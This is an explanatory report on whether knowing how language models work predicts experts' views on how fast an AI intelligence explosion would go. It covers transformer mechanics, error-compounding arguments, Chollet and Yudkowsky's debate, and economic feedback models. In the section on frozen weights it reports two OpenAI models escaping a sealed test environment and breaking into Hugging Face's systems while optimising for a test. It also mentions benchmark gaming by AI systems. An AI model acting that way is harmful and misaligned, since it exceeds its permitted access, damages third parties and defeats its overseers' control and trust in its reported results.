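# Does understanding how language models work predict what experts believe about the speed of an intelligence explosion?

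## What it means to understand a language model, and what an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build still better ones faster, until they no longer need human help. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and for decades it was a thought experiment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones, and specialists argue about whether an explosion will follow and how fast it would be.

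Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that produce text and computer code one small piece at a time. Some engineers who could describe every stage of building a language model think a rapid intelligence explosion is very unlikely, while others with the same knowledge expect one within a few years. Whether understanding these models moves a person towards either view depends on what there is to know about them and on which belief is at issue.

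### How a language model works

A language model consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a small program that does arithmetic with them. In 2024 Meta published the weights and design of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI safety theorists who want to halt the race to superhuman AI, describe this model step by step in *A Full Description of an LLM*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Newer models are more complicated, and many use only a fraction of their weights for each piece of text, but they work in broadly the same way.

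The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 of them. For each token the program looks up a list of 16,384 numbers, called a vector, and all later steps work on these vectors.

The next step is attention, the distinctive feature of the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, so that "right" can take on a different meaning after a word about directions than after a word about opinions. The program computes queries, keys and values, which are shorter lists of numbers, from every vector. It multiplies a token's query with an earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the query (−1, 1, −2) scores 3 against the key (1, 2, −1) and 1 against the key (−2, 1, 1). If each weight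 is two raised to the power of the score, the weights are 8 and 2, and the token takes 80% of its new information from the first key's value and 20% from the second's.

The feed-forward network, another block of arithmetic, then transforms each vector separately. Attention and the feed-forward network together make up one layer, and Llama has 126. After the last layer, the program converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and starts again.

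The weights start as random numbers. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over existing text and compare its probabilities with the token that came next. A procedure called gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would have made the right token more probable, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Meta did this with 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 38 septillion calculations (38 followed by 24 zeros).

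Developers then refine the result in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes reinforcement learning as an important method at this stage. The model receives a reward for good outputs and a penalty for bad ones, which can be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code runs. Developers have also trained models to write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and by early 2026 progress came increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation at the time of use. Calling a language model a next-token predictor therefore describes its output and its pre-training accurately, but omits the effects of post-training. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards favours whatever sequence of tokens solves the problem,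 whether or not a human would have written it.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. A conversation with a user changes the text the model works on but not the model itself. As Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) explain in *Learning on the Job*, an AI agent that handles a difficult request today has to work it out again if the same request arrives tomorrow. They gave a model with frozen weights an external notebook, where it could write down a lesson after each attempt and look it up later, and tested it on customer service for a simulated bank. When the model was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of a version without the notebook. When it also received the correct solution after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times as high. The system therefore improved without any change to its weights, although part of the gain is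 plain recall, because the model was retrying the same tasks on which it had taken notes. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for the company that makes the memory system.

Other methods change the weights themselves during use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods along with memories and libraries of reusable skills, and treats the old restriction of learning to a training stage as a design choice. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise call the separation of training from running a temporary fact about current AI. So although companies usually run their models with fixed weights, this is probably not a necessary feature of language models.

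### What researchers can and cannot explain

Everything described so far is public, and an undergraduate can learn it. Engineers can specify every multiplication Llama performs, but they often cannot explain why one design works better than another. Llama's feed-forward network uses a formula called SwiGLU, which researchers found by trying many variants. "GLU Variants Improve Transformer", which introduced the formula, attributes the success of such designs to "divine benevolence".

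The trained weights are even harder to understand. Nobody wrote them, and a reader can't work out how the model uses the word "right" from the list of 16,384 decimals that represents it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that when a language model summarises a document, its makers do not know at any precise level why it chooses one word over another. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compared building these models to growing tomatoes, because a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works.

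Interpretability research tries to find out how language models work internally. Researchers examine the numbers inside a running model and look for patterns that correspond to something a person would recognise. Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, lists concepts that researchers can detect while a model is working, including the Golden Gate Bridge, refusal to answer and the option of deceiving the user. He also says that no one can follow all of a model's thoughts all of the time. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its results on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and writes of language models on its front page that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on If Anyone Builds It, that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British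 parliament in 2023 that recent advances had solved this problem, and that researchers at the leading companies publicly contradicted it.

By September 2026 every frontier AI company had a team for this work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but the companies still learned what their models could do chiefly by giving them tasks. No one can tell from a model's weights whether it could run a research programme. Even an expert who knows the architecture perfectly has to infer that from tests, past trends or theory, and experts who know the same architecture can reach different conclusions.

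### Good's argument

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later term "singularity" to the same paper.

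Good's argument needs assumptions that he did not include. A machine that designs better than any human does not automatically design something better than itself. Even if it does, each improvement might be smaller than the one before. Building AI also takes chips, electricity and experiments that run for weeks. A more intelligent machine may need less of these, but it cannot do without them. These points do not refute Good, but his "unquestionably" depends on several claims about how research works.

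Good also thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought. But he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", whose behaviour his own theory would only partly explain. Engineers have since built such circuitry with less understanding than he thought they would need.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave each of the 25 researchers they interviewed a definition of an intelligence explosion. They defined it as AI developing more advanced AI, which then develops even more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time", so that capabilities grow exponentially. Under this definition, the process sustains itself past a certain point and no longer requires human intervention.

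The definition describes how an intelligence explosion proceeds but not how long it takes, so one lasting two months or twenty years would satisfy it. It also doesn't fully specify the growth curve, so two interviewees could accept it and have quite different curves in mind. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period. If every round is both quicker than the last and a bigger proportional step, growth is faster than exponential.

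### Arrival, feedback and speed

Conversations about an intelligence explosion tend to conflate beliefs about three questions: when human-level AI will arrive, whether AI research will then speed up its own progress, and how fast that process will go if it does.

Besides making the feedback argument, Good thought that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks such predictions, lists that forecast as wrong, but the missed date doesn't affect his feedback argument. The timing of human-level AI is still a separate question from whether an explosion follows and how fast it happens. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI with human-like abilities in all areas, Axios reported.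 Someone could agree with Brockman and still doubt that an explosion will follow, or could expect human-level AI only in 2060 and everything after that to happen in a few months.

Feedback, in which AI improves AI, can make capability grow at very different speeds, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that each generation of AI builds the next, and that the next is twice as capable. If every generation takes a year, growth is steadily exponential, and capability increases about a thousandfold in ten years. If the first generation takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, growth runs away, and the whole endless series fits inside two years, at least on paper. If each generation takes a year but the gains halve, from 100% to 50% to 25% and so on, growth levels off, and capability never reaches five times its starting level.

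Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term recursive self-improvement for the feedback loop in this broad sense, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon die away. He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to reach infinity at all. Which of these paths is plausible depends largely on how much improvement further research effort produces, which economic models express as the returns parameter r.

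A survey that asks only what year human-level AI will arrive therefore cannot show whether respondents expect an intelligence explosion.

This report uses two labels that are not established terms. *Mechanistic pessimism* is doubt about a fast intelligence explosion based on how language models work, for example on their training objective or their fixed weights. Doubt based on an expected shortage of chips does not count. *Forecast optimism* is the expectation that an explosion will come soon or run fast. Neither label implies a view on whether AI will be good or bad for people. Someone who expects an explosion by 2028 and expects it to kill everyone is still a forecast optimist. A mechanistic pessimist may be hopeful about AI and expect it to be useful for decades without an explosion.

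### Five things an expert might know

"Expert" is an equally loose word. When most people say that somebody understands the technology, they mean that the person knows *language model mechanics*, or how developers build, train and run a model. This includes the architecture, the training objective, the data, reinforcement learning and use at run time. Such knowledge is most directly relevant to what the present design makes easy or hard.

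Interpretability researchers instead know what has formed inside particular networks after training. They might notice that a model has learned either more or less than its behaviour suggests. They are also best placed to say how much remains unexplained.

Daily work at a frontier AI company gives a third kind of knowledge, much of it unpublished. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop, found that these companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. One participant, who worked at a frontier company, had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Such experience is good evidence about which tasks AI has taken over, but it comes from inside an organisation with a product to sell, and one person's tasks may be a poor guide to the pace of the whole field.

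The economics of research concerns that pace: whether discoveries get harder to make, how much a doubling of researchers adds, and which step holds up the others. A person can study all this without being able to explain how a language model's attention mechanism works. Toner and colleagues separate the work of research engineers, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from that of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and choosing which experiments should get scarce computing power. If AI makes the engineering work a hundred times faster but the scientific work no faster, the scientific work soon limits the overall pace. Toner and colleagues concluded that experts' expectations vary with their assumptions about how AI research works, and that there is still little data on which to base an agreed picture of it.

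Finally, AI safety theory deals with what goals a trained system might acquire and what a system more capable than its overseers might do. Good's argument has long been part of that literature, so people who study it know the case for an explosion well, but they don't necessarily know the engineering. Yudkowsky describes a conference in Washington where two programmers asked people who worked on AI policy to explain a transformer, and said he was the first who could. This is a single anecdote, and it flatters the person telling it, but it shows that people can know one of these subjects without knowing another, and that one person can know several.

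Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude from the state of the science that an expert who claims technical knowledge rules out danger from advanced AI should be able to name the formula or experiment that rules it out. They think nobody has done so. The demand is reasonable, and it applies equally to an insider who is sure that an intelligence explosion is close.

### Prediction and effect

Understanding predicts belief, in the statistical sense, if knowing how much a person understands improves a guess about what that person expects. To test this, a researcher would measure understanding with questions that have right and wrong answers, because job titles and confidence are weak evidence of knowledge. The researcher would then ask about arrival, feedback and speed separately. The sample would also need people who differ in what they know, because a quiz on attention can't predict differences in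 belief among 50 people who can all explain attention.

Even a clear correlation would not show that understanding *changes* belief. In an invented group of 200 researchers, half work at a frontier AI company and half at universities. The company teaches its staff how it trains its models, so 80 of its 100 researchers know the details, compared with 20 of the 100 at universities. The company's researchers are also more likely to expect a fast explosion, for reasons unrelated to this knowledge. The table shows how many in each group expect one.

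| Employer | Know the details of training | Do not know them |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| University | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Both together | 62 of 100 (62%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

A survey that did not account for employers would find a gap of 24 percentage points between knowledgeable people and the rest, although there is no gap among people with the same employer. Knowledge predicts belief here because it indicates where a person probably works. Teaching the university researchers how the company trains its models would not change any of their forecasts.

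The overall figures can even show the opposite of the real effect. Suppose that knowledge makes people more sceptical. At the company, 65% of those who know the details expect an explosion, compared with 75% of those who do not. At the universities, the shares are 25% and 35%. The combined figures are then 57% and 43%, so the knowledgeable still look more inclined to expect an explosion, although knowledge lowers the share by ten points in both workplaces.

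Comparing people with the same employer fixes the problem in both examples, but it can also hide a real effect of knowledge. People may change their minds because of something they learn only at the company, such as by watching an unreleased model do a week of research. If everyone inside has seen this and nobody outside has, a comparison among colleagues would miss its effect. Causation may also run the other way, because someone who already expects an explosion has a strong reason to study language models or apply for a job at a company that builds them. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned that "deep believers" are drawn to the work in this way.

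To settle part of this question, researchers could teach language model mechanics to a random half of a group and ask everyone for their forecasts before and after the course. Random assignment would keep employer and prior belief from influencing who took the course, so any difference that emerged between the halves would be an effect of the teaching. This works for knowledge that a course can teach, but nobody can randomly assign people to spend five years inside a frontier AI company. Evidence about that kind of understanding has to come from comparing people who chose their own careers.

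## Arguments from how language models work to how fast they could improve themselves

Engineers, academics and critics have proposed several arguments that use how language models work to justify forecasts about an intelligence explosion. Most of these arguments concern what the present design can or cannot do. Reaching a conclusion about speed takes at least one more step, which people often skip.

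### Errors that compound

The best-known argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He supposes that when an autoregressive model, such as a language model, writes one token at a time, each token has some small probability, e, of taking the answer off course. If these mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them, the probability of writing n tokens without one is (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially as the text gets longer. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces the best-known version to a paper LeCun wrote in 2022. LeCun still held this position in September 2025, when he told a seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

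With one error per thousand tokens (e = 0.001), a model has a 37% chance of producing 1,000 tokens, a page or two, without a mistake. For 10,000 tokens the chance is about 0.005%, or one in 22,000. Research projects involve far more text, so if the formula held, a model could almost never finish one, let alone design its own successor.

Now suppose the model repairs 99% of its errors before they do any harm. The rate of lasting errors drops to 0.00001 per token, and the chance of getting through 10,000 tokens without one rises to about 90%. This calculation still treats errors as independent and equally likely at every token, so the earlier pessimistic result came from assuming that nothing repairs mistakes. LeCun has acknowledged a different weakness, calling independence "a very strong assumption" in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

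Repair at a fixed rate only delays the problem, though. At a million tokens, the same model is back to 0.005%. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with one in which the model can repeatedly go off track and recover. If it goes off track once in a thousand tokens and then has a one-in-ten chance of recovering at each further token, it will be on track about 99% of the time, however long the text. This describes programming fairly well, since a failed test sends the model back to try again. It fits less well when an early mistake can't be detected until the end.

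Real models also handle their own mistakes worse than these calculations assume. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. Among the first group of models, which answered without reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, despite having all the facts and the complete plan. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors afterwards. Bigger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that models reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else but miss the identical error in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" removed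 89.3% of this blind spot. A repair rate of 99% is therefore an illustration and can't be assumed for real models.

Others dispute that every token carries the same risk of error. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, review studies in which only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that the dangerous errors concentrate in those tokens. But if the same number of errors falls on a tenth of the tokens, the chance of a text without errors is almost unchanged. Their objection therefore also depends on the hypothesis that crucial tokens become rarer as a text grows, and they acknowledge that they have not fitted their model to measurements.

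Engineers can also correct errors from outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of the model and kept drawing answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right answer wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). When p is 99%, a lead of three votes gives a 36% chance of a million correct moves in a row, and a lead of four gives 99%. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake, using a fairly small model with no special training in reasoning. But voting works only if the right answer is also the most common one. The researchers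 also divided the puzzle into small steps themselves, and nobody has such a list of steps for building a better AI.

The same formula can also support a forecast of fast progress. Sinha and colleagues use it to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, which is ln(0.5) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. A model with 99% accuracy can complete 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show on a test of short questions, therefore lets a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. In their 2025 tests, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go, while the next-best model completed 432.

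LeCun's second mechanical objection is that a language model uses the same amount of computation for every token, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one unless the answer is longer. Developers responded by making the answers longer. OpenAI researchers who trained a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad told Scientific American that they had extended its thinking time from minutes to hours, with surprising gains. LeCun would probably not count this as planning, which he thinks should happen in an abstract representation before any words appear. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise treats compounding errors as only part of the worry that such models cannot plan ahead.

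LeCun, however, expects a different architecture to succeed where language models fail. His argument, if sound, applies only to language models. If they helped people find the better architecture, an intelligence explosion could begin soon afterwards even if he is right about them.

### The ceiling of human text

Another argument is that because pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, the model can at best write what a person would have written. On this view, a model limited to human ideas might speed up research by working cheaply, but it could not keep building minds that are each better than the last.

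LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would "never approximate human intelligence". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who quotes them in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, writes that people have bodies and purposes of their own and learn by intervening in the world. She also describes failures that would be odd in a system that understood arithmetic. For example, researchers at Apple found that models made mistakes on a sum about picking kiwis when it included the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were small. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

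These are good reasons to think that models learn differently from people and fail at different things, but they do not establish a limit on how capable models can become. Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone who multiplies two large prime numbers can print the product first and the primes after it, but a model that predicts the primes has to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying. In a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered, the Google researcher Adam Brown compared next-token training to evolution, where a simple rule has also produced complicated results.

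Reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples, provided that something can score the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasized this in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned without human games by playing against itself, and in three days it surpassed everything that people had learned about Go. Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so in 2017 a sceptic could reasonably doubt that the result would carry over to open-ended reasoning.

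Mathematics provided a much harder test in 2026. In January the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that current models were at about the level of a contest problem. *The Month AI Conquered Math*, published by The Algorithmic Bridge, calls that view obsolete by May. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Quanta Magazine describes this as the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and adds that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Ten more major results followed in the summer. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that the company had tried other major problems without success.

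On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of computation, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

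One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture as the claim that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, prints messages that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, sent while reading the AI's version. She found the paper horribly written and its central construction a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists had been using. Aaronson also lists a positive answer to a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. Most experts, he says, had expected the opposite answer, so a model that could only repeat expert opinion would have been unlikely to find that proof.

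Other results look more like skilled recombination. The paper with a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two otherwise unrelated problems, but still called the solutions "deeply creative". Much human mathematics consists of applying a known trick somewhere unexpected, so recombination can still be creative.

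In mathematics, therefore, training on human text does not confine a model to human ideas, although Henry Wilton complains in the same collection that the models learned to reason by copying reasoning that mathematicians had made available for free. The results do not show how much of the advance came from reinforcement learning, larger models or longer thinking, and they provide little evidence about subjects where nobody can check an answer.

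The October papers also did not immediately make AI faster. One of them gives a faster method for multiplying matrices, the operation on which language models spend most of their computation, so it looks like literal self-improvement. But theoretical speed-ups of this kind usually save time only on matrices far larger than those chips handle in practice.

### Weights that do not change on the job

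In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) responded in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* with an argument based on models' fixed weights. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter point out that the break-in did not change the models' weights, so the models learned nothing from it. Making a smarter model requires another training run, with human-curated data, tens of thousands of chips and enormous amounts of energy.

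Most commercial models do have frozen weights, but that does not rule out an intelligence explosion. In the explosion Good imagined, each machine creates a better successor, and a model with frozen weights can write the code, generate the data and plan the experiments for the model that replaces it. Riemer and Peter concede that models already do some of this, but reply that a person still starts every such loop. That was a good objection to Altman's claim about July 2026. It is much weaker as a forecast, because frozen weights do not prevent a program from starting a training run.

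Fixed weights may still affect how fast the process goes. If adding new lessons to the weights requires a full training run of three months, there can be at most four generations a year. If each generation doubled capability, the gain would be sixteenfold in a year, which is fast but not a matter of days. Developers can shorten the wait by repeating only the post-training stage, or by giving the model written notes of the kind that helped the simulated bank's customer service agent. It is unclear whether notes can replace the years of experience that make a good researcher, since looking up an old solution is easier than developing a feel for a subject.

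### Research without an answer key

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can mark the answers, which it can't do for much of research. A researcher has to decide which question deserves a year of work, whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug, and when to give up. One of the OpenAI researchers who spoke to Scientific American said more broadly that the tasks involved in general intelligence "won't be easy to judge as correct or not".

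Mathematicians say the same about their own subject, even though a computer can check a proof. Lauren Williams of Harvard told The Washington Post that people wrongly imagine mathematicians pulling a conjecture out of a box and trying to prove it (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). But in October OpenAI's model did have such a collection of 4,000 problems, including many that mathematicians had spent decades singling out as worth solving. Willison (2026) reports that Terence Tao expects large collaborations in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical grunt work.

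Improvements to AI are harder to check than proofs in pure mathematics but easier to check than claims in history. Useful measures include how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how many programming tasks it completes, and how much a given result costs. An AI system could propose a thousand changes to a training method, try each on a small model and keep the best. But a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and testing it at full size can take weeks on very expensive machines. Judging an entire research direction takes even longer, and often nobody finds out what the neglected alternative would have produced.

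Benchmark scores can also mislead. Riemer and Peter describe the Hugging Face break-in as a case of models optimising for a test and finding security loopholes in the process. A system rewarded for raising benchmark scores might similarly learn to raise them without making a better model. The more research a company gives such a system, the more it depends on scores that are hard to game.

However, the range of work that machines can check has been growing. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By October, 42% of its results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. This checking matters because OpenAI withdrew three other proofs and repaired 14. Lean cannot check whether a theorem was worth proving,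 but human researchers have no automatic check for that either. They acquire judgement from slow, noisy feedback on which ideas worked out. A model might learn something similar from the published record, though that record omits most of the failures.

Of the arguments for a slow explosion based on how language models work, this one has held up best. It gives reason to expect that AI will take over different parts of research at very different times, and that people or expensive experiments will slow the rest for a while. It gives no reason to think AI will never be able to do the remaining parts.

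### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, so he knows the engineering. He published "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" on 27 November 2017. His argument does not depend on how language models work and would apply equally to any other kind of AI. He was therefore not a mechanistic pessimist in that essay, by this report's definition.

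Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system. A clever person who grows up alone in a jungle invents little, he said, because most human ability comes from tools, books and other people. He added that very intelligent individuals do not take over the world. He concluded that civilisation as a whole builds AI, and that a single superhuman machine, like a single person, could not build something more intelligent than itself. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet* he grants that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but says that tweaking one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His main example is science, which he says attracts exponentially more people and money yet advances at a roughly steady pace.

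Yudkowsky's reply in MIRI's article went through the essay passage by passage. Its most damaging point was that the essay's comparison with clever people reveals little about a mind that thinks a thousand times faster, because humans differ only slightly in brain size and hardly at all in speed. Similarly, nobody would infer from the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket that humans cannot reach the Moon. Yudkowsky also pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, on its own, had surpassed what a civilisation of Go players had built up over centuries.

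The disagreement over bottlenecks is harder to settle. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up 50-fold. He thereby conceded a good deal to Chollet, since 95% of the extra speed is lost. Yudkowsky also broadly agreed that science had not been accelerating in recent decades, but he blamed human bureaucracies, which an AI might avoid.

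Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, took a position between the two in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains what individuals achieve, but he thought that scientific progress does accelerate, because scientists use the results to build better tools for science. He wrote that discovery would also speed up if one could simulate a larger population of average people at higher speed.

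Yudkowsky and Barak do not share Chollet's conclusion, and their technical knowledge does not explain the disagreement. The three differ about what limits the growth of knowledge, which is a question about the history and economics of research.

### Copies, parallel work and automatic tests

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls talk of recursive self-improvement "a rhetorical crutch" that spares people from discussing technical details. That is a fair criticism of some enthusiasts, but there are also technical arguments for rapid self-improvement, and they are no harder to understand than LeCun's formula.

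One argument is that a language model can be copied, whereas each human researcher starts from nothing and takes more than twenty years to bring up and educate. Yudkowsky raised this contrast in his reply to Chollet. A language model's knowledge is stored in a file. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, and a second copy is as capable as the first as soon as it runs. When a company improves a model, every copy of the new version has the improvement.

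Companies can also run many copies of a model at once, because training it takes far more computation than using it. Producing one token takes about two calculations per weight, or 810 billion for Llama, so the 38 septillion calculations used to train it could instead produce about 47 trillion tokens. If training took 90 days and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the same chips could in theory run about 120,000 copies continuously for the next 90 days. The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Still, a company that trained a model as good as its own researchers would, within days, have many more researchers than any laboratory in history.

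Adding workers does not increase output proportionally, however. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who agreed on their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human minds combine badly, and expects machines to share information far more efficiently. They may, but copies of one model have the same knowledge and the same blind spots, which is less true of people in a crowd, so a hundred thousand copies might only explore variations on one idea. Arbuzov and colleagues make the related point that a majority vote removes random errors but does not help when every copy lacks the same fact.

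The last of these advantages is that computers can test code. Building AI is largely writing software, and a computer can often check within seconds whether a program runs, gives the right output and is faster than the previous version. This makes up for much of a model's unreliability. The model from the beginning of this section had a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without an error. If it makes ten independent attempts and a test picks out a correct one, the chance of success is 99%. The same tests supply rewards for reinforcement learning, so models can get better at programming without new human examples. However, a test only covers what its author thought of, and a program can pass every test and still implement a bad idea.

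These facts about current language models give solid support to one part of the fast view, that the amount of research labour could grow very suddenly. How much faster AI would then improve depends on what the extra labour can achieve with the available chips, which we can't determine from how language models work. Optimistic forecasters who infer a hundred-thousandfold speed-up directly from a hundred thousand copies skip this step, and LeCun's followers skip a similar step when they infer the end of progress from a per-token error.

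### Experts who claim to know more

On the If Anyone Builds It page "What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?", Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue that the main reason to learn the basics is to see "how little anybody knows about modern AI". To support their demand that experts who offer reassurance name a formula or experiment, they say they can't recall a case in which experts claimed that their knowledge was entirely inaccessible to technically literate outsiders and turned out to be right.

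LeCun's argument is easier to check than Newport's. LeCun wrote down a formula and named its strongest assumption, so other people could work out where the formula fails. Newport says superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", but he doesn't name the innovations or explain how he counted them.

Insiders who are sure of a fast explosion face the same demand. They may well have seen something important, but if nobody understands why one architecture works better than another, nobody can be certain that the next five improvements will come on schedule. Yudkowsky and Soares are consistent with this in at least one place, where they write that the next breakthrough on the scale of the transformer "might or might not" take AI past a critical threshold. Elsewhere they note that current models have about 1% as many weights as a human brain has synapses, and suggest that this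 makes it easier to see why AI will not stay at its present level. By their own standard this is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many weights a given ability requires, so nobody can use the comparison to predict when AI will improve or how fast.

Ignorance is a reason to doubt extreme forecasts, such as a 95% or a 0.1% probability of an explosion by 2028, but it is little reason to doubt the wide range of probabilities in between. It is also less of a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares than for a forecaster, because a case for caution needs only a serious possibility of disaster.

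People often have skills that they can't put into words. An experienced engineer may sense that a training run is going wrong long before a chart shows it, because they have watched many runs and seen how each one ended. That sense deserves some trust about whether the next model will be better at programming. But no engineer has watched an intelligence explosion begin, or fail to begin, so none has been able to learn which signs to look for.

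## Models of how AI research speeds itself up

Economists have found that steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has needed ever more researchers, because people find the easier ideas first. For an intelligence explosion to happen, each improvement in AI would have to add enough automated researchers to more than offset the growing difficulty of the work.

### The feedback model

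A stands for the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) introduces the feedback with an example in which research consists of writing papers. One automated researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double A. After two months, the same chips can run two automated researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the first of these, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the one before, two researchers finish the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

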